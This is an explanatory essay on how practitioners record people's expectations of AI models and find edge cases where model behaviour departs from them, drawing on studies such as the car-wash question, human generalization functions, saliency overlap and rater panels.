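# Finding the inputs on which an AI model behaves differently from what people expect

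## What counts as an edge case, and for whom

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from data to turn an input, such as a photograph, a loan application or a question, into an output. People who build, check or use a model rely on their beliefs about how it behaves whenever they don't inspect every output. An edge case is an input on which the model behaves in a way that clearly differs from what people expected, whether better or worse. Practitioners collect edge cases as reference points for testing and explaining the model. They record what people expect, find inputs on which the model behaves differently, check that the difference is real, and then explain it.

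*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a public catalogue of odd behaviour in language models, includes a clear example. An English prompt describes an overcrowded lifeboat that will sink unless someone goes overboard. It asks whether a strict utilitarian must sacrifice one passenger, and how that view compares with virtue ethics. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model from China, answered in Russian. The answer is otherwise relevant, comparing the case to the trolley problem and setting out to discuss it from both ethical perspectives.

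Most readers of that prompt would expect a reply in English. An expectation can be a prediction, made before seeing the output, of what the model *will* do, or a belief about what it *should* do. A Russian reply to the lifeboat prompt violates both, since few people would predict it and few would want it. Often an output violates only one. For example, someone who has watched a chatbot invent quotations all week predicts that it will invent another, but still thinks it should not.

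The departure is the measured difference between the expectation and the behaviour. For the lifeboat prompt, a natural measure is the share of replies in Russian, which is expected to be zero. The measure has to be a share because a language model normally picks each piece of text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. When Chowdhury and colleagues sampled many replies for the behaviours in their catalogue, some behaviours appeared in 1% of replies and others appeared consistently. A tester who samples ten replies has slightly less than a 10% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time, and needs about 300 replies for a 95% chance.

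A question that spread online in February 2026 shows how far a single sample can mislead. The speaker wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to each model once and then ten more times. Eleven models answered correctly the first time, but only five of them did so in all ten later runs. One of the eleven, Perplexity's Sonar, failed all ten, while GLM-4.7 was wrong the first time and then right in six of the ten. OpenAI's GPT-5 was right in seven of the ten, a departure of 0.3 for anyone who expected "drive" every time. With only ten runs, the 95% confidence interval around GPT-5's result stretches from roughly 35% to 93%, so the test shows that GPT-5 is unreliable on this question but doesn't establish how often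 it fails.

Unexpected successes count as well. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had spent several weeks on a problem about a network of *m*³ points with three one-way links leaving each point. The task is to divide all the links into three closed routes, each visiting every point exactly once, by a method that works for every *m* above 2. His friend Filip Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic. About an hour later, on its thirty-first exploration, Claude produced a construction that worked for every odd *m* Stappers tried, up to 101, and Knuth then proved it for all odd *m*. Knuth opens *Claude's Cycles* (2026) with "Shock! Shock!" and concedes that he will have to revise his opinions about generative AI. Claude's answer was correct but contradicted his expectation of what the model would do. He recorded that expectation after the event, which makes it weaker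 evidence than a prediction written beforehand. Expectations also change over time. By 6 March his note reported a proof by GPT-5.4 Pro for even *m* from 8 upwards, and someone who meets the problem after reading that has less reason to be surprised.

### What practitioners look for

Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies, in fields from banking and healthcare to the operation of oil pumps. Their subject was interpretability, roughly how well people's picture of a model matches what it does. They sorted the people involved into three roles:

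- Model builders design, develop and test the model and fit it into the organisation's systems. Most are data scientists or engineers.
- Model breakers know the field or the law well enough to notice when the model goes wrong, though they may know little about machine learning. Physicians, product managers and auditors are examples.
- Model consumers use the output to make decisions, as a bank's representative does with a loan model.

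One person may hold several roles at once.

Builders spend much of their time validating a model on individual cases. They work with breakers to assemble test cases for which they know how the model should behave. They also look for edge cases, which Hong and colleagues describe as "cases for which the model is particularly uncertain or may behave unexpectedly". Many interviewees did not trust aggregate statistics alone to validate a model. A physician who worked with a model of patient mortality wanted above all to prevent "catastrophic misclassification", such as failing to treat a critical patient in intensive care. Identifying which mistakes are catastrophic requires medical knowledge.

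The three researchers therefore argue that more systematic ways of finding edge cases, which they call "anchors" for interpretability work, would make that work more productive. ("Reference point" is a safer term, because Anchors is also the name of a method that explains single predictions by rules.) They ask for tools that help a person state an expectation, see where the model departs from it, gather evidence about whether the person or the model is right, and then change the model. The interviews support the need for such tools better than they support the claimed gain in productivity, because the researchers didn't build or test any. Most of the interviewees were data scientists, so the study's evidence about consumers' expectations is largely secondhand.

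Those expectations can differ sharply from a builder's. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners who build products on language models. One of them, who worked on a voice interface for cars, described sessions in which users think aloud while they try the system. When the model does something only roughly related to the request, the technical staff call it a bug because it departs from what the system should do, but the user is delighted because it did what they wanted.

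Whether an input is an edge case also depends on what a person knows about the model. *Rare LLM behaviours*, a list of model oddities that invites contributions from readers, mentions that Google's Gemma and Gemini models act strangely about dates after the end of their training data. Insiders know this and would predict it, but a newcomer would not, so a question about such a date is an edge case only for the newcomer, at least in terms of what the model will do.

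### Groups of inputs and groups of people

Hong and colleagues write that people can identify edge cases in two ways, between a model and an individual, and between a model and a group of people. Later tools mostly draw a different contrast, between a single input and a group of inputs. For example, Chowdhury and colleagues cluster similar prompts into patterns of behaviour. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (Warren and Keane, 2023) extends counterfactual explanations, which state what change to an input would have changed the output, from one input to many similar ones. Its example is a repeating pattern of illness in a group of patients. The patients count as inputs here because the model makes predictions about them and nobody asks what they expected of it.

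A model can behave unexpectedly on a single input or on a slice, which is a group of inputs that share a describable property, such as "photographs taken at night". The expectations can be one person's or those of a group of people, considered together. This gives four combinations.

A consultant in the study by Hong and colleagues supplies a case of one person and a slice. He used the word "superstition" for a client's inaccurate belief that something was always true. He made a point of finding out such beliefs, most of which would turn out to be correct and some of which were folk wisdom. A belief of the form "X is always true" covers every input of some kind, so a model that contradicts it does so on a whole slice. (The client may have been a company; it counts as one person here because it held one belief.)

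An edge case can be a slice of inputs on which models differ from a group of people, and the car-wash question belongs to a larger family of questions that includes such a slice. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote scenarios with an unstated constraint and asked human raters and ten models to choose between two actions. In the "presence" slice, some object has to be at the destination. The models' choices satisfied the constraint in 73% of samples on that slice, compared with at least 92% on each of the other kinds of constraint. Human raters' choices satisfied it in 96.5% of ratings across all kinds of constraint.

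| | One person | A group of people |
|---|---|---|
| **Single input** | The network problem: Knuth did not expect Claude to solve it, and it did for odd *m*. | The car-wash question: 71.5% of 10,000 people chose "drive" in Wunderlich's test, while 42 of 53 models first said "walk". |
| **Slice** | The "superstition": a client of one of Hong and colleagues' interviewees believed that something was always true, and some such beliefs proved wrong. | Errands that need an object at the destination: Li and colleagues' raters nearly always respected hidden constraints, and models often missed this one. |

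Both human figures in the right-hand column record what people would do themselves. Nobody asked them what a model would say, so the figures are evidence about what people think a model should answer, and only indirectly about what they would predict it to answer. The two figures also measure different things. The 71.5% comes from a large crowd who answered one question by pressing one of two buttons. Li and colleagues used 22 trained annotators and kept only the scenarios on which those annotators largely agreed, which, as Li and colleagues point out, makes their human figure optimistic.

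### Errors, outliers, traps and uncertain predictions

People who use a model seldom expect it to be perfect, so many of its errors fall within the margin they allow. If a model forecasts 1,000 sales for a week and the total is 1,050, the error surprises nobody. The technical head of a software company, interviewed by Hong and colleagues, said that a human forecaster is often wrong by a little because one assumption was off, while a system that has learned from data without any information about how large demand could reasonably be can miss by orders of magnitude. A forecast of a million sales for the same week would fall far outside the margin and count as an edge case.

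A statistical outlier is an input unlike most of the data. It is also an edge case if the model handles it differently from what people expect. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability (2018)* tested this with apartments of unusual configuration, which a model priced too high. Participants who could not see how the model worked wrongly assumed it would account for the unusual configuration, so their guesses of its price were too low. These apartments were edge cases for them. In one version of the experiment, participants saw the model's workings and could predict its prices fairly well, so the prices of the same apartments surprised them much less. An ordinary input, such as a question about washing a car, can also be an edge case if the model's response is unexpected.

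An adversarial input is one that somebody has built to make a model fail. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, constructed 1,145 of them, each a request with an impossible premise hidden among numbers. If a strong model avoided the trap in a draft, another model rewrote the draft to hide the trap better, and the selection favoured drafts that produced severe failures. Even so, Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the twelve models tested, avoided the trap in 54.8% of the items. If it points out that a lighter will not work 50 metres under water, it has done what a user would expect, so the input is adversarial but not an edge case. Failures on the remaining items do depart from what a model should do, but Wu and colleagues built the set to expose weaknesses and say that it does not estimate how often they occur in everyday use. The lifeboat prompt, by contrast, reads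 like an ordinary essay question.

Uncertainty is the hardest of the four to separate from the others, because the description by Hong and colleagues joins it to unexpected behaviour with an "or". *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios (2024)* measures a language model's certainty by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often it picks each option. On a dilemma with no obvious answer, an even split shows that the model is uncertain but doesn't violate any expectation. A strong, steady preference might be more surprising there, and the same paper suggests that training on human preferences may instil some. On the car-wash question, by contrast, 33 of the 53 models never answered "drive" in ten runs, so they were certain, and wrong in a way that few people would want. Li and colleagues avoided the problem by excluding scenarios in which both actions remained acceptable.

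### What an average conceals

Most published scores are averages over many inputs, and an average reveals little about where the failures are. In a broader test of 14 models, Li and colleagues found a mean accuracy of 84.2% on questions with a hidden constraint. Accuracy was 61.5% on the presence slice and ranged from 81.7% to 93.3% on the other four kinds of constraint. Someone who knew only the overall figure would expect roughly one error in six on an errand like the car wash, but would see more than one in three.

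An average also doesn't reflect inputs that the test leaves out. If the speaker only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, walking is fine. Claude Opus 4.6 scored perfectly when the constraint applied, but after a small edit removed the constraint, it still chose the more cautious action in 18% of samples. The human raters did the same in about 10% of their ratings.

A model's average score can rise while its score on some kinds of question falls. Li and colleagues told Llama 4 Scout, a model from Meta, to list the necessary conditions before answering, and counted a prompt as correct only if all ten samples were right. The model's score over the whole test rose from 51.2% to 57.8%. Its score on the questions where a hidden constraint applied, which the instruction was meant to help with, fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

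## Recording what a person expects of a model

Unlike Knuth, testers can write down their expectations before they see what the model does. The form of the record matters too, because it determines which departures a tester can measure later. For the lifeboat prompt, a person could write down any of the following:

- an expected answer: "a reply in English";
- a probability: "a 99% chance of a reply in English";
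- an expected reason: "the language of the question will decide the language of the reply";
- a rule for all such inputs: "the model should reply in the language of the question".

The rule concerns what the model should do, while the other three, as worded here, predict what it will do.

### An expected answer

Researchers can record what answer a person expects from a model even when a question has no correct answer. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) did this for economic choices in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*. They recruited 300 people in the United States, who first made nine choices of their own for small sums. One was how many of 100 tokens to bet on a 35% chance of tripling the stake, and another was how many tokens to give to a stranger. The participants then read the exact instructions that an AI chatbot had received for choosing on a busy user's behalf, and predicted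 its average choice in the same nine problems and one new one. To give participants a reason to report what they really believed, the researchers paid ten cents for each prediction within 10% of the average choice of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. Individuals also leaned towards whatever they had chosen for themselves. He and colleagues separate these two errors with a formula:

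predicted choice = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + *r* × (model's choice − average human choice)

Someone who judges the model correctly has ρ = 0 and *r* = 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people give a stranger 30 tokens on average, the model gives 60, and one participant would give 50. If that participant has ρ = 0.5 and *r* = 0.2, they predict that the model will give 25 + 15 + 6 = 46 tokens, 14 fewer than it does.

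In a follow-up experiment, 300 new participants predicted other people's choices. They relied on their own choices about as much as the first participants had, but their predictions were substantially more accurate. In the main experiment, experience with AI tools made no visible difference to accuracy.

An expected answer doesn't show how confident the person was. Two participants may both write "46" when one is nearly certain and the other is guessing. Recording an expected answer is also impractical for open requests, such as writing an essay, because a person would accept thousands of different replies.

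### A probability that the model will be right

A stated probability records confidence, but somebody has to decide what counts as a right answer, and a reply that is partly right has to go into one category or the other. Suppose a person gives a 95% chance that a model will answer a question correctly, and the model fails. Let *b* be the stated probability and *y* the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. There are two simple ways to score the departure:

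- The signed gap is *b* − *y*, which here is 0.95 − 0 = 0.95. A positive gap means that the person expected too much of the model and a negative gap means too little. If the model had succeeded, the gap would have been −0.05.
- The logarithmic score is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the person gave to what actually happened. The person gave failure a 5% chance, so the score is −ln(0.05), or about 3.00. If the model had succeeded, it would have been 0.05. Lower is better.

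The logarithmic score rises steeply with misplaced confidence. If the model fails, a person who gave it a 60% chance of success scores 0.92, one who said 99% scores 4.61, and one who said 100% scores infinity. Testers therefore have to rule out answers of 0% and 100%. The score is useful because people do best on average by stating what they really believe.

A person who expects a model to be right 95% of the time expects about one failure in twenty, so a single failure is weak evidence against that belief. Averaging over a slice of inputs gives a better test. In the invented example below, a person thinks a model has a 95% chance of labeling each of 100 photographs correctly.

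| Slice | Photographs | Labelled correctly | Mean signed gap | Mean logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taken by day | 80 | 76 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Taken at night | 20 | 13 | 0.30 | 1.08 |
| All | 100 | 89 | 0.06 | 0.38 |

Over the whole set, the person is only slightly too optimistic, and the night photographs account for all of the gap. If the model's true success rate on night photographs were 95% and its failures were independent, the chance of seven or more failures in twenty would be about 3 in 100,000.

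Signed gaps can cancel out. A person who gives 95% to ten questions that the model gets wrong, and 5% to ten that it gets right, has a mean gap of zero but a mean logarithmic score of 3.00, so both are worth reporting. When a model's answers vary between samples, *y* becomes the share of right answers. GPT-5 answered the car-wash question correctly in 70% of samples, so a stated 95% would give a gap of 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25.

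Asking a model for the probability that it will succeed doesn't reveal what people expect, and its answer is a poor substitute for an expert's judgement, although asking it would cost less than asking people. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) applied the mean signed gap to models' forecasts of their own success on 1,140 Python programming tasks and found that every model tested was overconfident. In *SciPredict* (2026), a test in which models predict the results of scientific experiments, human experts' ratings of difficulty and feasibility tracked the models' accuracy better than the models' own ratings did.

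### How one answer changes the next expectation

Nobody can state a probability for every possible input, so people generalize from the few answers they see. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people do this. Its "human generalization function" is the rule by which people revise their belief about how a model will answer one question after seeing it answer another.

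Each item in their survey had three steps. A participant read a question *x* and stated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. The participant then saw how a model had answered a different question, *x*′, and finally gave a new probability for *x*. The belief change is the second probability minus the first:

Δ = *b*(*x* | *x*′) − *b*(*x*)

Someone who moves from 60% to 75% has a belief change of 0.15. The survey never named a model, so the answers reflect beliefs about language models in general.

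The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, which cover subjects from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. A pilot with random pairs showed that the function is sparse, meaning that people did not change their belief at all for most pairs. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, has little bearing on whether a model can do arithmetic. To avoid collecting thousands of examples in which beliefs did not change, Vafa and colleagues ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and drew most of the next stage's pairs from those it ranked highest. They collected 18,972 examples in total.

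They then tested how predictable the changes are, using 492 pairs kept out of training. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a pair that changed people's beliefs above a pair that didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. The simplest baseline used only whether the model had answered *x*′ correctly, and scored 0.60. BERT, which also had the text of both questions, scored 0.81. GPT-4, with ten examples in its prompt, scored 0.64. People's generalizations therefore follow patterns that a program can learn from the wording of the questions. The 0.81 probably overstates how well BERT would do on ordinary pairs, because the researchers drew the test pairs from the top and bottom 1% of the survey's ranking, where the differences are largest.

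BERT predicts that people change their beliefs about a model more often after a wrong answer than after a right one, with average probabilities of 46% and 32%. The difficulty of the question also seems to matter. If a model answers an easy question about colours correctly, people are unlikely to change their minds about whether it can answer a hard chemistry question, but they are more likely to if it gets the easy one wrong.

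#### When a better model misleads people more

A model that answers more questions correctly can still serve people worse if they use it for questions it gets wrong. Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that both answer all arithmetic questions correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. If users know that the first model can only do arithmetic and use it only for that, it is always right. If they assume the second can do all mathematics and divide their questions equally among the three topics, it is wrong a third of the time.

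To test real models for this effect, the researchers scored people's beliefs about them with a weighted accuracy:

score = *yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

Here *b* is the belief, after seeing one answer, that the model would be right. When the model is right, the score is *b*. When it is wrong, the score is the belief that it would be wrong, multiplied by α, which sets how much wrong answers matter. If a wrong answer does α times as much harm as a right answer does good, a person should use the model only when *b* is at least α/(1 + α). This threshold is 50% when α = 1 and 99% when α = 99. The researchers divided the total by its maximum so that scores run from 0 to 1.

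They compared eight models on 500 pairs of questions. GPT-4 scored best at the 50% threshold, with 0.569. At the 99% threshold it scored worst, with 0.379, while Alpaca, a far weaker model, scored best, with 0.392. The order at both ends was the same with a weighted version of the logarithmic score.

The reversal is smaller than the ranking suggests. At the 99% threshold, nearly all the weight falls on questions that the model got wrong, so a score of 0.38 or 0.39 means that people would have given those wrong answers a little over a 60% chance of being right. This was true of all eight models. The estimates are therefore better evidence that people could not tell where any of these models would fail than that GPT-4 was the most misleading. GPT-4 probably came last because people see more right answers from a stronger model and raise their expectations even for questions it will get wrong.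 The beliefs in this comparison were also BERT's estimates, since no participant judged the eight models by name.

All eight models are from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication on newer ones. Vafa and colleagues warn that the function may differ from person to person and may change as people get to know language models better. They also note that their participants saw only one answer before revising a belief.

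Newer work on related questions has mixed results. Dreyfuss and Raux, in *Human Learning about AI*, report that people project human difficulty onto AI, treating a failure on a task that humans find easy as strong evidence that the AI is bad overall. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected the same result. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and earned ten cents for each correct guess about whether it would succeed. The researchers made the tool fail on one, three or five of the ten, with the failures either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex.

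The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The computer drew a random price, and anyone whose bid was at least that high paid the price and used the tool, so it was in participants' interest to bid what the chance was worth to them. Mean bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Mean bids were 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But a questionnaire about how useful participants expected AI to be showed a small effect in the predicted direction.

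One possible explanation is that the pattern of errors was easy to spot, because the diagrams came roughly in order of difficulty. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept strange failures if they can see where those failures occur.

Bids are an indirect record of expectations. Someone who had seen nine successes in ten and cared only about the money would bid about 45 cents, well above the observed 27. But participants had to write the instructions for the tool themselves, so a low bid may reflect doubts about those instructions or the effort of writing them. It may also reflect a dislike of gambling.

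### An expected reason

A model can give the right answer for a reason that nobody expected, and neither an expected answer nor a probability will reveal it. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, compare the parts of an input that a model relied on with the parts that people marked as important. The human marks might be a box around the object in a photograph, or the phrases in a beer review that describe its smell. The model's side comes from a saliency method, a program that estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the output. With *G* as the set of features that people marked and *S* as the set that the saliency method picked out, there are three scores between 0 and 1:

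- IoU is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. It is 1 only if the sets are identical.
- Ground truth coverage is the share of *G* that is also in *S*.
- Saliency coverage is the share of *S* that is also in *G*.

Suppose a person marks 100 pixels and the saliency method picks out 50, of which 40 lie inside the marked area. Ground truth coverage is 40/100, or 0.40, saliency coverage is 40/50, or 0.80, and IoU is 40/110, or 0.36. Together, these scores mean that the model relied mostly on the object, but only on part of it.

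These scores let an analyst sort thousands of inputs instead of looking through them one at a time. Ranking the images the model labelled correctly from lowest to highest IoU brings up cases where it was right for an unexpected reason. Boggust and colleagues found eight recurring patterns by combining the scores with whether the output was correct. The examples are photographs.

| Overlap between the two sets | Model is right | Model is wrong |
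|---|---|---|
| High IoU | *Human aligned*: a trailer truck, recognised from nearly the whole truck | *Confuser*: a moped, labelled "motor scooter" |
| High saliency coverage, low ground truth coverage | *Sufficient subset*: a tractor, recognised from its tyre | *Insufficient subset*: a shopping cart with two whippets in it, labelled "whippet" from the dogs' faces |
| High ground truth coverage, low saliency coverage | *Context dependent*: a streetcar, recognised from the car and the tracks | *Context confusion*: a trailer truck beside a field, labelled "harvester" |
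| Low IoU | *Sufficient context*: a snowmobile, recognised from a helmet | *Distractor*: a moped near a church, labelled "church" |

The researchers tried the method with a dermatologist, who spent half an hour examining a model that classifies skin lesions as malignant or benign. When the model relied on the lesion itself, the dermatologist began to trust it. When it also relied on the surrounding skin, the dermatologist was intrigued, because cancerous cells can extend beyond the visible edge. In other images, the model called lesions benign because of artefacts elsewhere in the picture, which appeared only in benign images in this dataset. After seeing how many such images there were, the dermatologist said, "I would discard the model." Most of those outputs could have been correct, in which case a list of the model's errors would not have included them.

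In a second trial, a machine learning researcher examined a model that rates beers from written reviews. The researcher found incomplete or wrong human marks in the reviews that an earlier manual analysis had missed. A low score can therefore result from errors in the marks. Each trial had one participant and no comparison group, so the trials show what the method can reveal but not how often it would help.

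The scores also depend on the saliency method, and several studies have questioned whether such methods reflect what a model does. The human annotations can also misrepresent what people expect. A box around a tractor records where the tractor is, and treating the box as the expected reason assumes that a person would use the whole tractor and nothing else. Few people would mark the tracks under a streetcar, though many would find it sensible to use them to identify it.

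### A written rule

A rule states an expectation for many inputs, including ones nobody has thought of yet. "Reply in the language of the question" covers the lifeboat prompt and millions of others. Some rules describe how outputs should change when inputs change. "A higher income should never lower the chance of a loan" is one example, known as a shape constraint. Rules work well for recording beliefs about what a model should do, but they usually omit exceptions (a request for a translation breaks the language rule) and don't record how firmly the person holds those beliefs. Someone also has to judge whether the model complied when this is less clear-cut than checking the language of a reply.

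Most users never write rules, so *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) infers them from users' complaints and corrections. The researchers started from 4.8 million real conversations with chatbots and looked at what users wrote after the first reply. If a user asks for a travel plan and then writes that it ignores their budget, the inferred expectation might be "the plan should fit the stated budget". The resulting test has 12,000 conversations and 34,876 such expectations, an average of 2.91 per conversation.

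In one experiment, a judge model, GPT-4o, rated how well new replies met each expectation, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). GPT-4o also scored highest of the six models tested, with an average of 2.72. The judge's ratings correlated strongly with human ratings (0.96) on a sample of 283 expectations.

Another experiment tested whether models could work out the expectations from the user's first message alone. A model listed up to *k* things that the user might expect, and the researchers calculated the coverage:

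coverage = average over conversations of (user's expectations that the list contains ÷ all of the user's expectations)

If a user has three expectations and the list contains one of them, coverage for that conversation is one third. Even with ten guesses, more than three times the average number of expectations users voiced, the strongest model covered only around 40%. Models anticipated wishes about organisation and presentation better than wishes about practical usefulness or following instructions. The other five were small open models with seven to nine billion parameters, so the results don't show how well the leading models of late 2026 would do.

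The source of the expectations also lowers the scores. Users write follow-ups about what the first reply lacked, so the data omit both the expectations it met and the users who got what they wanted and left. A follow-up may also express a wish that the user formed only after reading the reply. Li, Wang and colleagues therefore measured how well models meet demands that an earlier reply failed to meet, which is harder than meeting a typical user's expectations. Their data are still valuable because the demands came from people who wanted something from the model. Different users may want different things from the same request, so a rule taken from one user's complaint may not hold for another.

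### When users know only the average

Often a person has no belief about a particular input beyond a general sense of how good the model is. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, works out what follows in a simplified mathematical setting. It rests on four assumptions:

- Tasks lie along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer is a number that wanders randomly along the line (a Brownian motion), so the answers to two tasks tend to differ more the further apart they are.
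- The model has exact answers at points scattered at random along the line, with λ points per unit of length on average. Between two points it makes the best possible estimate by drawing a straight line from one answer to the other.
- Using the model on a task is worth 1 − σ²/*q*, where σ² is the expected squared error on that task and *q* is the user's tolerance for error. Tolerance is low when mistakes are expensive or hard to check. Doing without the model is worth 0.
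- The user knows the average error but can't see the error on the task at hand.

The error is zero at the known points and largest in the middle of the gaps between them. Averaged over a gap of length *X*, it is *X*/6. A randomly chosen task is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one, because long gaps take up more of the line. Gans illustrates this with a bridge made of 2-metre and 8-metre spans in equal numbers. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span length weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. With randomly scattered points, the average gap has length 1/λ, but the average gap around a task is 2/λ. The average error is therefore 1/(3λ), twice the 1/(6λ) obtained from the average gap length.

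The main result is that a user who can't see the local error should use the model only if *q* is at least 1/(3λ). A test that weighted every gap equally would halve this threshold, so some users who followed it would rely on the model when they would be better off without it.

A user who could see the error on each task would use the model only where σ² is below *q*, and would always gain something on average. At the threshold, relying on the model blindly is worth nothing, but seeing the error is worth about a third as much as having a perfect answer to every task. Below the threshold, a slightly better model doesn't help users who can't see the error, because they still won't use it.

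In this setting, users can meet edge cases even when their general expectation is exactly right. Someone who expects the average error on every task has a mean signed gap of zero over the whole line, but expects too much of the model in the middle of long intervals between known points and too little near those points. Increasing λ, which is how Gans represents a larger or better-trained model, makes errors smaller on average but leaves them just as uneven relative to that average, because long intervals are still just as long compared with the average interval.

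These conclusions depend on how the known points are spread. If they were evenly spaced, the doubling would disappear, and if they were more clustered than randomly scattered points, the penalty would be larger. A developer can therefore help users either by adding knowledge everywhere or by filling the longest gaps, and the second becomes more valuable relative to the first as the model improves.

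## When groups of people expect different things

An average can hide differences between people as well as between inputs. Suppose users ask a chatbot to set a reminder for 5/6 and it chooses 5 June. Suppose also that 90% of British users expect that date but only 10% of American users do, because most Americans read 5/6 as 6 May. A tester who surveys equal numbers from each country and pools the answers will find that 50% expected 5 June, and so might not classify the output as unexpected, even though it surprises 90% of American users.

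The mean signed gap can even vanish. Count each person who expects 5 June as 1 and everyone else as 0, take the average, and subtract the share of the chatbot's samples that choose 5 June:

| Samples that choose 5 June | British users | American users | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.1 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| 50% | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| 0% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

A chatbot that picks between the two dates at random departs from what each group expects, but it matches the expectations of the pool as a whole. Pooling also hides the smaller group's surprise when the groups differ in size. If Americans made up a tenth of the pool, 82% of the pool would expect 5 June (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and a chatbot that answered 5 June would look normal.

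Separate averages for each country would reveal the problem, but a tester can calculate them only if they recorded each person's country. If the tester had recorded age instead, every age group might show 50%. Vafa and colleagues estimated the human generalization function only for all their participants together, so their estimate can't show whether some groups generalize differently.

### Many raters with recorded backgrounds

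Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected enough ratings of each chatbot conversation to compare how different groups of people judged it. The conversations had at most five turns, and in them people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe or undesirable answer. The main part of the dataset has 350 conversations and 123 raters in the United States, recruited across three age groups and four ethnic groups. Every rater judged the chatbot's last reply in every conversation by answering 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, their rating counted as "unsafe".

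The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 ratings per conversation, while most projects collect three to five. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". A second part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from 173 raters in India and the United States.

Safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and the majority of the crowd disagreed with them on 34%. In 30% of the conversations the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe", and in 4% the reverse. So for about a third of these replies, whether the chatbot behaved as it should depends on whose judgement a tester uses. The raters had already read the replies, so their answers show what they think a chatbot should say but little about what they would have predicted it to say.

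Dividing the 104 raters by three age groups and five ethnic categories (some raters were multiracial) leaves only about seven people per combination. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes a larger effort for programs that generate images, with 23 to 25 raters from each of 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. Each rater judged only about 50 pairs of a prompt and an image, so most pairs have just one rating from each combination. Testers can therefore use the data to estimate how a combination of traits relates to ratings in general, but not how people with those traits would judge a particular image.

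Groups of people don't always differ. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom, chose between actions in everyday scenarios, with ten raters per scenario. Different demographic groups favoured actions that showed a given trait about equally often. But those rates are averages over many scenarios, so two groups could disagree on individual scenarios and still have equal rates if their differences cancelled out.

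### Panels built from models of individual raters

Few projects can pay a hundred people to judge every input. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, trained a program to predict how each person who had rated part of a dataset would rate something new. Their data came from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, a survey in which 17,280 people rated social media comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). There were 107,620 comments with five ratings each, and the participants had also given their gender, race, age, politics and other details. The method has four steps:

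1. The program learns from the text of each comment, the rater's background and the rater's own ratings, much as a film service learns its customers' tastes.
2. The person designing the system fills twelve seats on a "jury" by describing who should sit in each, for example six women and six men.
3. The program draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating of a new comment and averages the ratings within each jury.
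4. The verdict is the median of those averages. A display shows how much the juries differ.

On 5,000 new comments, jury learning's predictions missed individual people's ratings by 0.61 points on average. A standard classifier, which makes one prediction per comment for everybody, missed by 0.90. When jury learning used only the raters' backgrounds and no information about them as individuals, the error was 0.81, so about two thirds of the improvement came from knowing the individuals. The standard classifier was also less accurate for some groups than for others, with an error of 1.12 for Black raters and 0.83 for Asian raters. With jury learning, these errors were 0.65 and 0.62.

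Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of those juries. The moderators gave non-White jurors 2.9 times the share they had in the original data. Their juries changed the standard classifier's decision on 13.6% of comments, on average, and the changes tended to be on comments that the original raters disagreed about. Some of these changes may not be due to who sat on the jury, because the study compared the juries with a different program, not with a jury that matched the original raters.

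A mixed jury can hide an edge case, as a pool can. For example, six British and six American jurors would split over whether 5 June is right. To find such cases, a tester can convene a separate jury for each group and look for inputs on which the verdicts differ. The program can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, which shows how much the verdict depends on the choice of jurors.

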